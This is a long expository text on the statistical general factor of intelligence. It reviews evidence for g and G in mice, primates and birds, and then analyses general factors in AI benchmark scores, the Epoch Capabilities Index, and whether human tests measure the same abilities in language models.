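In the top row, species C does best on both tests and A does worst. Within each species, individual scores could still vary randomly around the average, so an animal that did well for its species in the maze would be no more likely than the others to do well at colours. In the bottom row, the order of the species reverses between the tests. But within each species, animals above average in the maze could also be above average at colours, which would give all three species a positive manifold.

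Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch point out in a commentary on Burkart and colleagues that g, the factor within a species, and G, the factor across species, can also have unrelated causes. Random changes to a complex system usually make it work worse, so an animal with many harmful mutations may do badly on many tests. This would produce g even in a species whose abilities were entirely separate. Such mutations would not produce G, but differences in brain size between species could.

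A g score measures an animal's position within one population, so it cannot place animals of different species on one scale. A mouse and a chimpanzee that are each one standard deviation above their own species' average have the same g score, regardless of which can solve more problems.

### The evidence from mice

The best evidence for g in animals comes from laboratory mice. Louis Matzel and colleagues at Rutgers University tested 56 mice on five learning tasks, as they describe in *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*. The tasks were fear conditioning, avoiding something unpleasant by staying still, solving a maze, telling odours apart, and navigating in a pool. These tasks made different demands on the senses and on movement, and the researchers chose a genetically varied strain so that the mice would differ more. Scores on all the tasks correlated positively, and one factor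 accounted for 38% of the variance.

Burkart and colleagues list 19 rodent studies, 18 of which reported a general factor, typically accounting for 30 to 40% of the variance. However, 13 of the 19 came from Matzel's laboratory and mostly used versions of the same five tasks. In the exception, a study of 60 mice, the first factor accounted for only 19.4% of the variance, but that analysis mixed the cognitive tasks with measures of activity and stress.

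In 2006, Matzel's group tested whether some mice do well on every task because they are calm or physically fit. The group took 21 further measures from 43 mice, including running speed, balance, grip strength and reactions to stress. Neither fear nor physical ability explained g, but mice that explored more tended to score higher. The group then used anti-anxiety drugs or early experience of new environments to make mice explore more, and neither improved learning. Fear is therefore an unlikely explanation of g in these mice.

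The laboratory also reported that practising demanding working memory tasks improved mice's performance on the whole battery, an effect that researchers have not reliably found in people. This happened mainly because the mice's selective attention improved, and the benefit was smaller when the practice required less attention. Process overlap theory predicts this if attention is one of the executive processes that many tests share. But the experiment used only 29 mice, and laboratory mice have little else to do, so they may benefit more from mental exercise than adult humans do.

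### Dogs, birds and primates

Outside rodents, the studies are fewer and usually smaller. The table shows most of those that Burkart and colleagues reviewed.

| Animals | Number tested | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border collies | 68 | 6 | g accounted for 17% of the variance |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | First factor accounted for 48% |
| Cotton-top tamarins | 22 | 11 | g, with no group factors |
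| Chimpanzees | 106 | 15 | Two factors |
| Chimpanzees | 99 | 13 | g |
| Bowerbirds | 21 | 6 | Weak evidence for g (27.5%) |
| Bowerbirds | 11 | 6 | First factor accounted for 44% |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | First factor accounted for 34% |

The macaques ranged from young adults to animals aged 29 and over, and their scores on the general factor declined with age. Some of the correlation between tasks may therefore reflect ageing, which would lower an old monkey's scores on most of them. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009), a study of tamarins, used a broader battery but had many missing scores.

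The two chimpanzee studies used versions of the same battery and reached different conclusions. Esther Herrmann and colleagues decided in advance which tasks belonged together, and in 2010 they found one factor for spatial tasks and another for a mixture of physical and social tasks. In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues derived the grouping from the data and found g. As in human data, g appeared in the unrotated analysis but seemed to vanish after a rotation that forces factors to be uncorrelated. Their factor was about 53% heritable, and the results held when they retested 86 of the chimpanzees two years later. But in a later analysis of the same scores, the tasks' loadings on the factor ranged from .05 to .61, so some tasks were almost unrelated to it.

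More recent studies are just as mixed. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports a general structure and notes that song sparrows are an exception among the birds tested so far. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024) reports a common factor above several narrower ones in dogs, but treats it as only a statistical construct until other evidence supports it. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 36 wild Australian magpies, three physical tasks loaded on one component and a social task loaded on another. One task is not enough to establish a separate social ability, however. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (2023) reports that the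 first component accounted for only 20.4% of the variance in wild mice and that some tasks did not load positively on it.

### How strong the correlations are

The strength of the correlations between tests is more informative than how often researchers find a general factor. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures in animals. The average was .185 (95% confidence interval .087 to .287), which they call relatively weak support for general intelligence.

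A low average correlation is compatible with the shares of variance in the table. Most animal studies report the simplest kind of general factor, the first principal component. When n tests all correlate at r, this component accounts for

share = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If five tests all correlate at .185, the first principal component explains (1 + 4 × .185)/5, or 35%, of the variance. With five uncorrelated tests, it would still explain 20%. Burkart and colleagues say the share in mice is similar to the 40% usual in humans, which is misleading because human batteries are longer. A share of 38% from five tests requires an average correlation of only about .23, while 40% from eleven tests requires .34.

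Small samples inflate the first component further, because unrelated tests correlate somewhat by chance. If 16 birds took six unrelated tasks, the first component would account for roughly 30% of the variance on average, not far below the robins' 34%. With 56 mice and five tasks, chance would produce about 28%, so Matzel's 38% is more convincing. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a 2019 study of pheasants, re-examined three earlier bird studies. Of the 15 correlations between tasks in each study, 8, 6 and 12 were below .25.

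Unreliable tests have the opposite effect and could hide a substantial g. A 2018 meta-analysis, *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, drew on 44 studies of 25 species and found that animals' performance was only modestly consistent. People can read instructions and answer dozens of questions in an hour, whereas an animal may need days of training to provide one score. If two tests each had a reliability of .3, a true correlation of .60 between the abilities would appear as .18 between the scores. Poirier's average therefore shows a weak manifold in animals' test scores, but the underlying abilities could be more closely related.

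Motivation can also distort the results in either direction. Among marmosets and related species, females seemed to solve problems better than males, but the difference disappeared once researchers accounted for attention. In memory tests with only two places to choose from, an animal that guesses still gets food half the time, so it has little reason to remember. If some animals were more eager than others on every task, they would do better on all of them and produce a general factor, while a lack of effort on only some tasks would weaken the correlations between tasks.

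The choice of analysis can also affect whether researchers find a general factor. Aellen and colleagues (2022) concluded that cleaner fish have none, but Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023) challenged that conclusion by reanalysing the same data in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*. If g exists in several species, it may differ between them. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018) cites the proposal that animals' scores depend more on learning by association, while people are more likely to work out a rule.

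### Whether primate species fall into an order

The evidence for G comes mainly from primates. In 2006 Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson combined published experiments on 24 groups of primates, most of them genera. The experiments covered nine kinds of problem, such as reaching around a barrier, choosing the string attached to food, keeping track of a hidden object, and relearning a choice after the experimenter switched the rewarded option. A model with a single G correctly predicted 85% of the rankings, a figure that is not comparable with a share of variance. Great apes ranked highest. In 2007 Deaner and colleagues found that G was strongly related to brain size, and that overall brain size predicted it better than brain size adjusted for body size.

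Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) counted published reports of behaviour in 62 primate species instead of testing animals. The reports covered inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food, and deceiving others. One factor accounted for 65% of the variance in these five counts. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, analysed much the same records and found that a single factor, G, accounted for nearly 62%. The abilities with the highest loadings on G also varied most between species and seemed to have evolved fastest. Fernandes and colleagues concluded that natural selection had acted mainly on G.

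Related species are not independent observations, which makes these correlations hard to interpret. Suppose five species descend from an ancestor that was good at both tool use and deception, and five others from an ancestor that was poor at both. The two abilities would correlate strongly across the ten species, but the pattern might come from a single evolutionary split. Biologists therefore use the family tree to estimate how much abilities changed together along its separate branches. Reader and colleagues included such an analysis, but the method depends on an accurate tree and reasonable assumptions about how traits evolve.

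Counting published reports introduces another bias. Scientists have watched chimpanzees for many thousands of hours, so they will have more recorded cases of everything than a rarely studied nocturnal lemur. This alone could create a general factor, so researchers correct the counts for how much each species has been studied. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys account for 96% of recorded tool use in primates. After correction, their rates were still two to five standard deviations above the average.

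After the correction, a few extreme cases can still dominate the result. If two measures were unrelated among 59 species, but three more species exceeded the rest by five standard deviations on both, the measures would correlate about .54 across all 62. Such a factor would separate a few exceptional primates from the others but would not rank the others. However, Reader's G also correlates with Deaner's G and with learning in captive animals, which biased field reports cannot easily explain. At least some of the differences between primate species therefore probably extend across many tasks.

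### Where a single order breaks down

In 2007 Herrmann and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on physical tasks, which involved space, quantities and causes. The children were far ahead of both groups of apes on social tasks, such as learning from a demonstration or following a gaze. If the species differed only in G, the gap should have appeared on both kinds of task.

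The children can still be ranked above the chimpanzees on these results, since they did at least as well in both domains, but a single number would misdescribe the difference. The comparison also depends on age, because older children would surpass chimpanzees on physical tasks as well. In addition, the children had the advantage of dealing with experimenters of their own species.

Researchers later adapted the same tasks for ravens in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020). Young ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on most of the tasks, but not on the spatial ones. A raven's brain weighs around 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400, so the link between G and brain size in primates does not extend to all animals.

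Studies that test individuals of several species in the same way have also failed to find G. *A Modular Mind?* (2012) analysed 17 tasks and 99 individuals from seven primate species, and its results did not fit a general factor. It also cites research in which the differences between macaques and baboons depended on the domain. Burkart and colleagues reply that individual scores contain more noise than species averages, and that G is hard to detect among species that have similar levels of it. Both points are reasonable, but the second implies that G is of little use for ranking species unless they differ widely in it.

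Some species are exceptional at one thing. Birds that store food can remember places remarkably well without being unusually good at other problems. Arden and Zietsch write that "a smart elephant makes a lousy bat", and the psychologist Howard Gardner suggests comparing species by their own strongest and weakest abilities instead of by how much g they have. Abilities that people commonly associate with general intelligence can also be unrelated to one another. In another commentary, Andrew Buskell and Marta Halina cite research on grackles and New Caledonian crows in which flexible behaviour was unrelated to innovation, problem-solving ability or brain size.

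### The dispute over general intelligence in animals

Burkart and colleagues argue that g and G together are better explained by general intelligence than by a mind made only of specialised modules, each of which evolved to solve one problem. In one example of a module, a digging wasp interrupted while measuring a hole for its larva has to restart the whole sequence. Burkart and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to reason and behave flexibly, and caution that a statistical factor does not necessarily measure it.

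Burkart and colleagues' main evidence is that G predicts results outside the data that produced it. Across 11 primate species, Deaner's G shared about 66% of its variance with performance on two tests of self-control. In one, an animal has to reach round to the open end of a transparent tube instead of grabbing at the food inside. They argue that separate modules would give each species a different set of strengths, and would need too little brain tissue to make G correlate with brain size. Modules could still produce G if some species had all the modules of others plus a few more, because those species would do at least as well on every test without any general ability. Burkart and colleagues consider this possibility, but think that such nesting would have to arise by chance.

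They also explain why a general ability might not show up as g. One chimpanzee may practise using tools until it becomes automatic, while another practises something else. Both would have used the same general ability to learn, but scores on different tasks would no longer correlate. This probably happens, but defenders of general intelligence could use it to explain away negative results unless researchers choose in advance tasks that the animals have not practised.

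Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait, so it cannot show how cognition works or evolved. Arden and Zietsch similarly argue that selection cannot act on G itself, only on real traits that G may or may not reflect. These are persuasive objections to treating G as the thing that evolved. G's correlation with self-control does not fully answer them, because self-control tests are also cognitive tests, so the correlation may simply extend the positive manifold across species.

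Ruben Arslan and colleagues add that abilities should correlate to some extent even if they are separate modules, because poor health or harmful mutations can affect all of them. They object that the review identifies no species in which a large, well-designed study looked for g and failed to find it, and they propose comparing cognitive abilities with traits such as health and size. Federica Amici and colleagues favour several broad factors, such as inference and working memory, each serving many purposes. This would avoid the choice between one general ability and many narrow modules. *“Birdbrains” should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g* (2017) criticises the review for relying too much on mammals.

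Other critics question the review's account of why general intelligence evolved. Burkart and colleagues emphasise social learning, which lets young animals acquire useful skills from experienced ones. Kay Holekamp and Risto Miikkulainen cite the octopus in reply, which solves problems and uses tools although it usually lives alone and dies young. In their response, Burkart and colleagues described the comments as partly incompatible and tried to turn the disagreements into predictions that experiments could test.

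By 2017, researchers had checked whether fear, motivation or physical ability could explain g in rodents, but not in primates. The best-controlled evidence therefore concerns differences among mice, while attempts to rank species depend mostly on primates. One of the most useful experiments would combine the controls from the mouse work with the species comparisons from the primate work.

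## General factors among AI models

Researchers can look for a general factor in any group whose members take the same tests, including AI models. For AI models, the tests are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. Most of the models studied are large language models, which learn to predict the next word in vast collections of text and can then answer questions, solve mathematical problems and write computer programs.

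### The first studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks, using data from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. The researchers included Andrew Conway, who had helped to develop process overlap theory. The models had between 0.4 billion and 530 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Scores on different tasks mostly correlated positively, with an average correlation of .56.

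Three factors described the scores better than one, so the researchers concluded that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic". They called the factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). The statistical fit was poor, which they expected with so few models, but a second method gave similar factors.

These factors also correlated with one another. Comprehension correlated .51 with reasoning and .43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated .22. The same calculation that gave loadings from three tests gives a general factor here, on which comprehension loads about 1.00, reasoning .51 and language modelling .43. These loadings are very uncertain because there were only 29 models, and the margin of error for the lowest correlation runs from −.14 to .53. Still, finding separate factors doesn't rule out a general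 factor among models, just as it doesn't among people.

A much larger study followed in 2024. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac chose 12 tests to represent four of the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, including fluid reasoning and specialised knowledge. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that the tests correlated .73 on average and that the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. The four abilities did not separate as planned, and the only other factor to appear combined knowledge and reading.

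Ilić and Gignac called the general factor "artificial general ability", a neutral term, because they left open whether the models mainly showed achievement rather than intelligence. Gignac and Eva Szodorai had suggested that current models may show achievement, because they defined intelligence as requiring success at novel tasks, and a language model may succeed because it has learned similar material in training. They had also proposed using "artificial general intelligence" to mean a positive manifold among AI systems, which could exist at any level of ability. Many computer scientists use that term to mean AI at a human level.

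The researchers also had to decide what counts as a separate model, because many of the 3,862 listed on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, were slight variations of one another. They removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names and sizes, which left 591. The results were similar in two larger samples that kept more of the duplicates. But models with different names can descend from the same original, which developers have trained further or merged with others. Like related species, these models are not independent observations, so even 591 of them provide less evidence than 591 unrelated people would.

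### One large factor in newer models

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, repeated the analysis with 156 models and ten newer benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Its loadings ranged from .77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, to .94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These loadings imply an average correlation of about .75.

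Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Most models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, so only 42% of the possible scores were available. Eight benchmarks overlapped enough to compare. All 28 correlations between them were positive, from .42 to .96, with an average of .82.

His main analysis used the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance. This is roughly twice the usual share for people, but a short test battery and a sample that mixes models from different years both raise the share.

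Each model's release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on individual benchmarks. If it accounted for 60% on all five and the models' scores were otherwise uncorrelated, every pair of benchmarks would correlate .60, and the first component would account for 68% of the variance. Testing children aged 5 to 15 together would also produce correlations between tests, since older children do better on nearly everything. Psychologists avoid this by comparing children of the same age.

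Krakauer similarly subtracted a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark. The average correlation was then .71 and the first component accounted for 77% of the variance, so most of the factor remained. Models that outperform others of the same date on one benchmark therefore tend to outperform them on the rest.

### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest when the laboratories were all building larger versions of much the same model, and weakened as they began to specialise. He divided the models into four periods and analysed four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

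| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | .72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | .90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | .73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | .43 | 64% |

In the last period, laboratories introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A second component appeared that seemed to separate models good at difficult reasoning from models good at recalling knowledge. Krakauer acknowledges that four models cannot confirm this component. They provide almost no evidence for it, because four unrelated benchmarks and four models would by chance give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance.

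The earlier fall from 92% to 80% is also uncertain. With only seven models, a true correlation of .80 can easily be measured as anything from about .10 to .97. Correlations also shrink when a group becomes less varied, as Spearman pointed out about university students. Models from a single six-month period may differ less than models from a whole year, and scores bunch together as they approach the maximum on an old benchmark. The factor could therefore shrink without any specialisation.

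Krakauer tested for a second factor in the larger samples using parallel analysis. He shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models, which destroys any real correlations, and kept a component only if it was larger than 95% of those from the shuffled data. No second component passed. In the main analysis, this result adds no evidence for a single factor, because a second component could not have passed. It needed to be larger than 1.48, but the five components must add up to 5 and the first was 4.50, which left only .50 for the other four.

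### Why the remaining correlations are negative

Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing the first component from the five benchmarks and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −.24. He took this as evidence that the general factor masks trade-offs, in which a model that gains in one ability loses in another. But the calculation would produce an average close to −.25 even if no trade-offs existed.

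The five benchmarks had almost equal weights on the first component, from .44 to .46. Removing a component with exactly equal weights amounts to subtracting each model's own average from its five standardised scores. The remainders must then add up to zero for every model, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. The variance of a total that is always zero is zero:

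5v + 20c = 0

Here v is the variance of each remainder, assumed equal for all five, and c is their average covariance. There are 20 covariances because each of the ten pairs counts twice. So c = −v/4, and the average correlation is c/v = −.25. With K benchmarks, the average correlation is −1/(K − 1), or −.33 for four. If each score were a general ability plus independent random error of equal variance, every pair of remainders would have exactly this correlation.

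Suppose a laboratory improves a model's standardised score in competition mathematics by .20 and its other four scores by .10. The average improvement is .12. If we subtract this average from each improvement, mathematics shows a gain of .08 and each of the other four scores appears to have fallen by .02, although the model improved on all five.

The differences between the correlations are more informative than their average. After the removal, competition mathematics and graduate science correlated .59, and school arithmetic and programming correlated .53, but school arithmetic and graduate science correlated −.80. A single factor with equal errors would have made all three about −.25. The first two pairs also had the highest correlations after Krakauer removed the time trend (.86 and .90), while the third had the lowest (.47). This suggests two group factors, one for difficult reasoning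 and one for more routine procedures, although the sample contained only 19 models. Such group factors resemble those in human test batteries and do not show that improving one ability harms another.

### Model size

Larger models tend to do better on many kinds of task, so size could produce much of the general factor. Burnell and colleagues found that the logarithm of the number of parameters correlated .70 with comprehension, .51 with reasoning and .49 with language modelling. Ilić and Gignac found that size accounted for about 25% of the variance in their general factor, with diminishing returns as models grew.

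Kearns examined the effect of size in 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, using 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. This benchmark contains tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and working out dates, on which earlier language models had done worse than the average human rater. Size alone accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. Scores on different tasks correlated .64 on average, and .48 after Kearns removed the part that size predicted. Size therefore explains some, but not most, of the positive manifold.

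Kearns argues that the largest factor in AI models' task scores is mainly a stand-in for the AI models' size. In an ordinary factor model, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. In Kearns's preferred factor model, which includes size, one factor accounted for 41% and another for 36%. But this version also treated the relation between ability and scores as an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, and a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same division, 41% and 37%. Including size therefore did not cause the split. The factor models also allowed the factors to correlate, so a general factor could still exist above them.

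The analysis suggested five factors in all, whereas Haznitrama and colleagues found one. This difference could come from the samples and tasks rather than from how the two groups of models are organised. A sample of thousands can reveal small factors that a sample of 156 would miss, and 19 puzzle-like tasks may separate abilities that broader benchmarks combine.

### Training, laboratories and the choice of benchmarks

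Most large language models have a similar design, and developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text. Krakauer suggests that either similarity could lead to positive correlations between test scores. However, these correlations reflect differences between models, so a feature that is identical in all of them cannot cause the correlations. Models do differ in the amount and quality of their training text, and these differences could raise or lower many scores together. Burnell and colleagues found almost no correlation between the amount of training text and any of their three factors, but the amount was similar for most of the models where it was known.

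Laboratories also try to improve their models in every area at once. They know which benchmarks customers and journalists will look at, and a laboratory with more money can hire more researchers, buy better data and train longer in every area. Krakauer points out that nobody redesigns people between intelligence tests to raise their scores. If some laboratories are better at improving their models than others, their models will do better in all areas, even if programming and general knowledge depend on separate parts of a model. Benchmark questions that leak into the training text could have a similar effect if some developers filter them out more carefully than others.

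Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. This selection makes a sample of released models unrepresentative, but it would probably weaken the correlations between test scores. If a company releases only models with a high enough total score, a model that is poor at mathematics must be good at something else to be released.

The general factor also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Many present written questions with definite answers, so a model that misreads instructions or formats its answers badly will lose marks on all of them. Haznitrama and colleagues interpret their large factor partly as a sign that current benchmarks are redundant. When they gave ten models picture-based matrix puzzles adapted from a human test, the scores correlated only .09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. A correlation from ten models is very imprecise,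 but a low one would be expected if the manifold were weaker outside the usual range of tasks. Adding more written examinations would make the general factor look secure without testing this possibility.

### Common causes, sampling and mutualism in AI

One of these influences, model size, may itself be a common cause rather than an alternative to one. Ilić and Gignac describe a 2023 experiment in which Rohan Anil and colleagues built versions of Google's PaLM 2 with 3.86 to 16.1 billion parameters. Scores tended to rise with size, though not at the same rate on every task. Because the researchers varied the size themselves, this is stronger evidence of a cause than any correlation between brain volume and g.

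A common cause of test scores is not necessarily a general ability. The number of parameters in a model is a resource, like shelf space in a library. A larger library can hold more books on both history and chemistry, so the sizes of the two collections would correlate across libraries even though knowing history does not help anyone understand chemistry.

Sampling could explain why scores on different benchmarks correlate. A benchmark may draw on thousands of facts and procedures that a model has learned, and these could correspond to Thomson's bonds. A larger or better-trained model will have learned more of them and will do better on most benchmarks, even if no single fact or procedure contributes to every score. Unlike Thomson's bonds, they would not vary independently, because a model's size and training affect how many it learns. Process overlap theory could plausibly apply too, since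 the ability to follow instructions and keep track of a long problem could limit a model's performance in many subjects.

Burnell and colleagues compared models with and without instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests. The tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of .44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−.50). The two groups also differed in other ways, so this does not prove that tuning caused both differences. If it did, a single general ability could not be the only influence on performance, because raising it would have improved both.

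Mutualism would require one skill to help a model acquire another during training. In 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues trained models on text with and without computer code. Adding code improved performance on reasoning tasks in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, and on tests of general knowledge by up to 4.2%. These gains fit mutualism, but programming and reasoning might also use some of the same learned procedures, as sampling theory suggests. The human trial in which a reading programme raised mathematics scores left the same ambiguity.

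AI models offer better ways than human testing to decide between explanations of the general factor. Researchers can train two copies of a model that differ only in one kind of text, save them at many stages and test each stage on other skills. If the extra text improves those skills, a benefit that keeps growing as training continues would favour mutualism, while one that appears as soon as the new skill does would favour sampling. Researchers can also disable parts of a finished model and see which scores fall. If disabling the same small part lowered all the scores in proportion to their loadings on the general factor, that would support a single mechanism. The factor analyses described here used only finished models' scores, so they cannot distinguish these explanations any better than human test scores can.

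### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Even without knowing what causes the general factor, one can use it to summarise models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, does something close to this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number. The index does not start from a table of correlations. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark, as a proportion of the maximum, follows an S-shaped curve:

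expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A program searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores. For example, an easy benchmark might have a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, and a hard one a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2.

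| Model's capability | Expected score on the easy benchmark | Expected score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |

The easy benchmark distinguishes the first two models better, and the hard one distinguishes the last two. Because the calculation also estimates each benchmark's difficulty, it can compare an old model and a new one that share no benchmarks, using models from the intervening years to link them. This is an advantage over Krakauer's method, which had to discard any model with a missing score and left only 19 of 39 in the main analysis.

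The numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, as would doubling both and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4, released in March 2023, is at about 126. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 shows a large improvement on these benchmarks, but saying that GPT-5 is a fifth more capable would be meaningless.

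The formula also assumes that capability has only one dimension. If one model has a higher C than another, its expected score is higher on every benchmark, and any exception counts as error. The strong positive manifold makes this a reasonable approximation, but for the same reason, a good fit is weak evidence that capability has only one dimension. Two models with different strengths, such as one better at programming and one better at mathematics, can receive the same C.

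In a 2025 article, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for a second dimension in benchmark scores. The first component again looked like general capability. Models that scored high on the second were relatively good at long tasks with software tools but weaker at mathematics and interpreting images, while models that scored low showed the opposite pattern. He named it after Anthropic's Claude models, which tended to score high on it. Such a component could reflect a lasting division between abilities, or just one company's training choices.

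## Whether one test can measure the same ability in humans and machines

The Epoch Capabilities Index compares AI models only with one another. To compare a model with a person, researchers need a test that both can take, and many have given language models intelligence tests, examinations and questionnaires written for people. A model's score is comparable with a person's only if the test measures the same ability in both, on the same scale.

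### Measurement invariance

This condition is measurement invariance, which Wicherts and colleagues tested when they compared IQ scores across generations. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply William Meredith's 1993 definition to language models. A test is invariant if

F(X | ability, group) = F(X | ability)

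where F is the distribution of scores X, and the bar means "given". Once we know the ability of a person or machine, knowing which group it belongs to must tell us nothing more about its likely score.

In the linear model, this becomes a condition on two numbers:

score = intercept + loading × ability + specific part

The intercept is the expected score of someone with an ability of 0, which here is the human average. Both the intercept and the loading must be the same for people and machines, or equal abilities will lead to different expected scores. (The full definition also requires the specific parts to have the same distribution.)

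Suppose that among people a reasoning test has an intercept of 50 and a loading of 8 points per standard deviation of ability. A machine whose true ability is +1 takes the test, and a psychologist uses the human intercept and loading to convert its score into an estimate of ability.

| Values for the machine | Expected score | Ability the psychologist infers |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept 50, loading 8 | 58 | +1 |
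| Intercept 66, loading 8 | 74 | +3 |
| Intercept 50, loading 4 | 54 | +0.5 |

Psychologists check for measurement invariance in stages. Configural invariance requires the same tests to load on the same factors in both groups. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), researchers cannot interpret a difference between two groups' average scores until they have shown scalar invariance, or its equivalent for rating scales.

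### How stored text can raise a score

A person has to hold a list of digits in memory to repeat it, but a language model can copy the list because the text stays in its input while it answers. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 models and compared the results with published human data. The models repeated nine digits correctly 75% of the time, against 33% for people. But they reversed three digits correctly only 61% of the time, against 96% for people. Hou and colleagues caution that the models' scores do not measure memory capacity.

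Recalling a list of words measures learning in people but mostly copying in models. On the first attempt, the models recalled 13.5 of 16 words, while people recalled 7.2. People then gained about 1.5 words with each repetition, and the models gained none.

Training text can raise scores too, if it includes the test questions. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, warn that a model may then reproduce memorised answers instead of showing its real ability. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the answers, chosen at random, and could solve a share p of the questions without having seen them. Then

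expected score = m + (1 − m)p

If a model has memorised half the answers on a test and can solve 60% of the remaining questions, it scores 80%. If its ability improves so that it can solve 80% of the remaining questions, its score rises only to 90%. Memorised answers therefore change both the intercept and the loading. New questions would solve this problem, but they would not stop a model from copying digits that are still in its input when a test asks it to recall them.

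Practice can also make a test a worse predictor of other abilities. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) points out that models have had access to far more practice material and past tests than a person could memorise. A large vocabulary suggests good reasoning in a person partly because vocabulary and reasoning correlate among people, who learn words from limited experience. A model trained on vast amounts of text could have a large vocabulary without reasoning well.

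### What a machine's IQ means

An IQ score is a position in a human reference population:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (X − μ) / σ

An IQ score is calculated from the total test score and the average and standard deviation of people's totals. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) explains that the Wechsler adult test compares people with others of the same age. A machine has no comparable age, so the tester has to choose an age group, and that choice can change the machine's IQ.

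A machine's IQ can be correct as a rank among people and still misleading as a description of its abilities. Suppose two tests correlate .5 among people, and a machine scores 4 standard deviations above the human average on one and 3 below it on the other. Its total is +1. People's totals have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 + 2 × .5) = 1.73, so the machine's total is .58 standard deviations above average, and its composite IQ is about 109. A person who scored .5 standard deviations above average on both tests would have the same IQ.

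The machine's profile, however, is almost impossible for a person. The difference between people's two scores has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 − 2 × .5) = 1, and the machine's two scores differ by 7. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the sum and the difference are independent, so the machine's squared distance from the average person is .58² + 7² = 49.3. The share of people at least this far from average is

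e^(−49.3/2) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹

or about 2 people in 100 billion, and only about 8 billion are alive.

A one-factor model fitted to people would give each test a loading of .71. From the machine's total, it would estimate a g of about .47 and predict a score .33 standard deviations above the human mean on both tests. The machine's scores are 4 standard deviations above the mean on one test and 3 below it on the other, so the predictions are wrong by 3.7 and 3.3 standard deviations. Its total is equivalent to an IQ of 109. In a person, that IQ would be informative about separate abilities because those abilities correlate among people. The human factor does not describe this machine, because its near-average total combines one very high score with one very low one.

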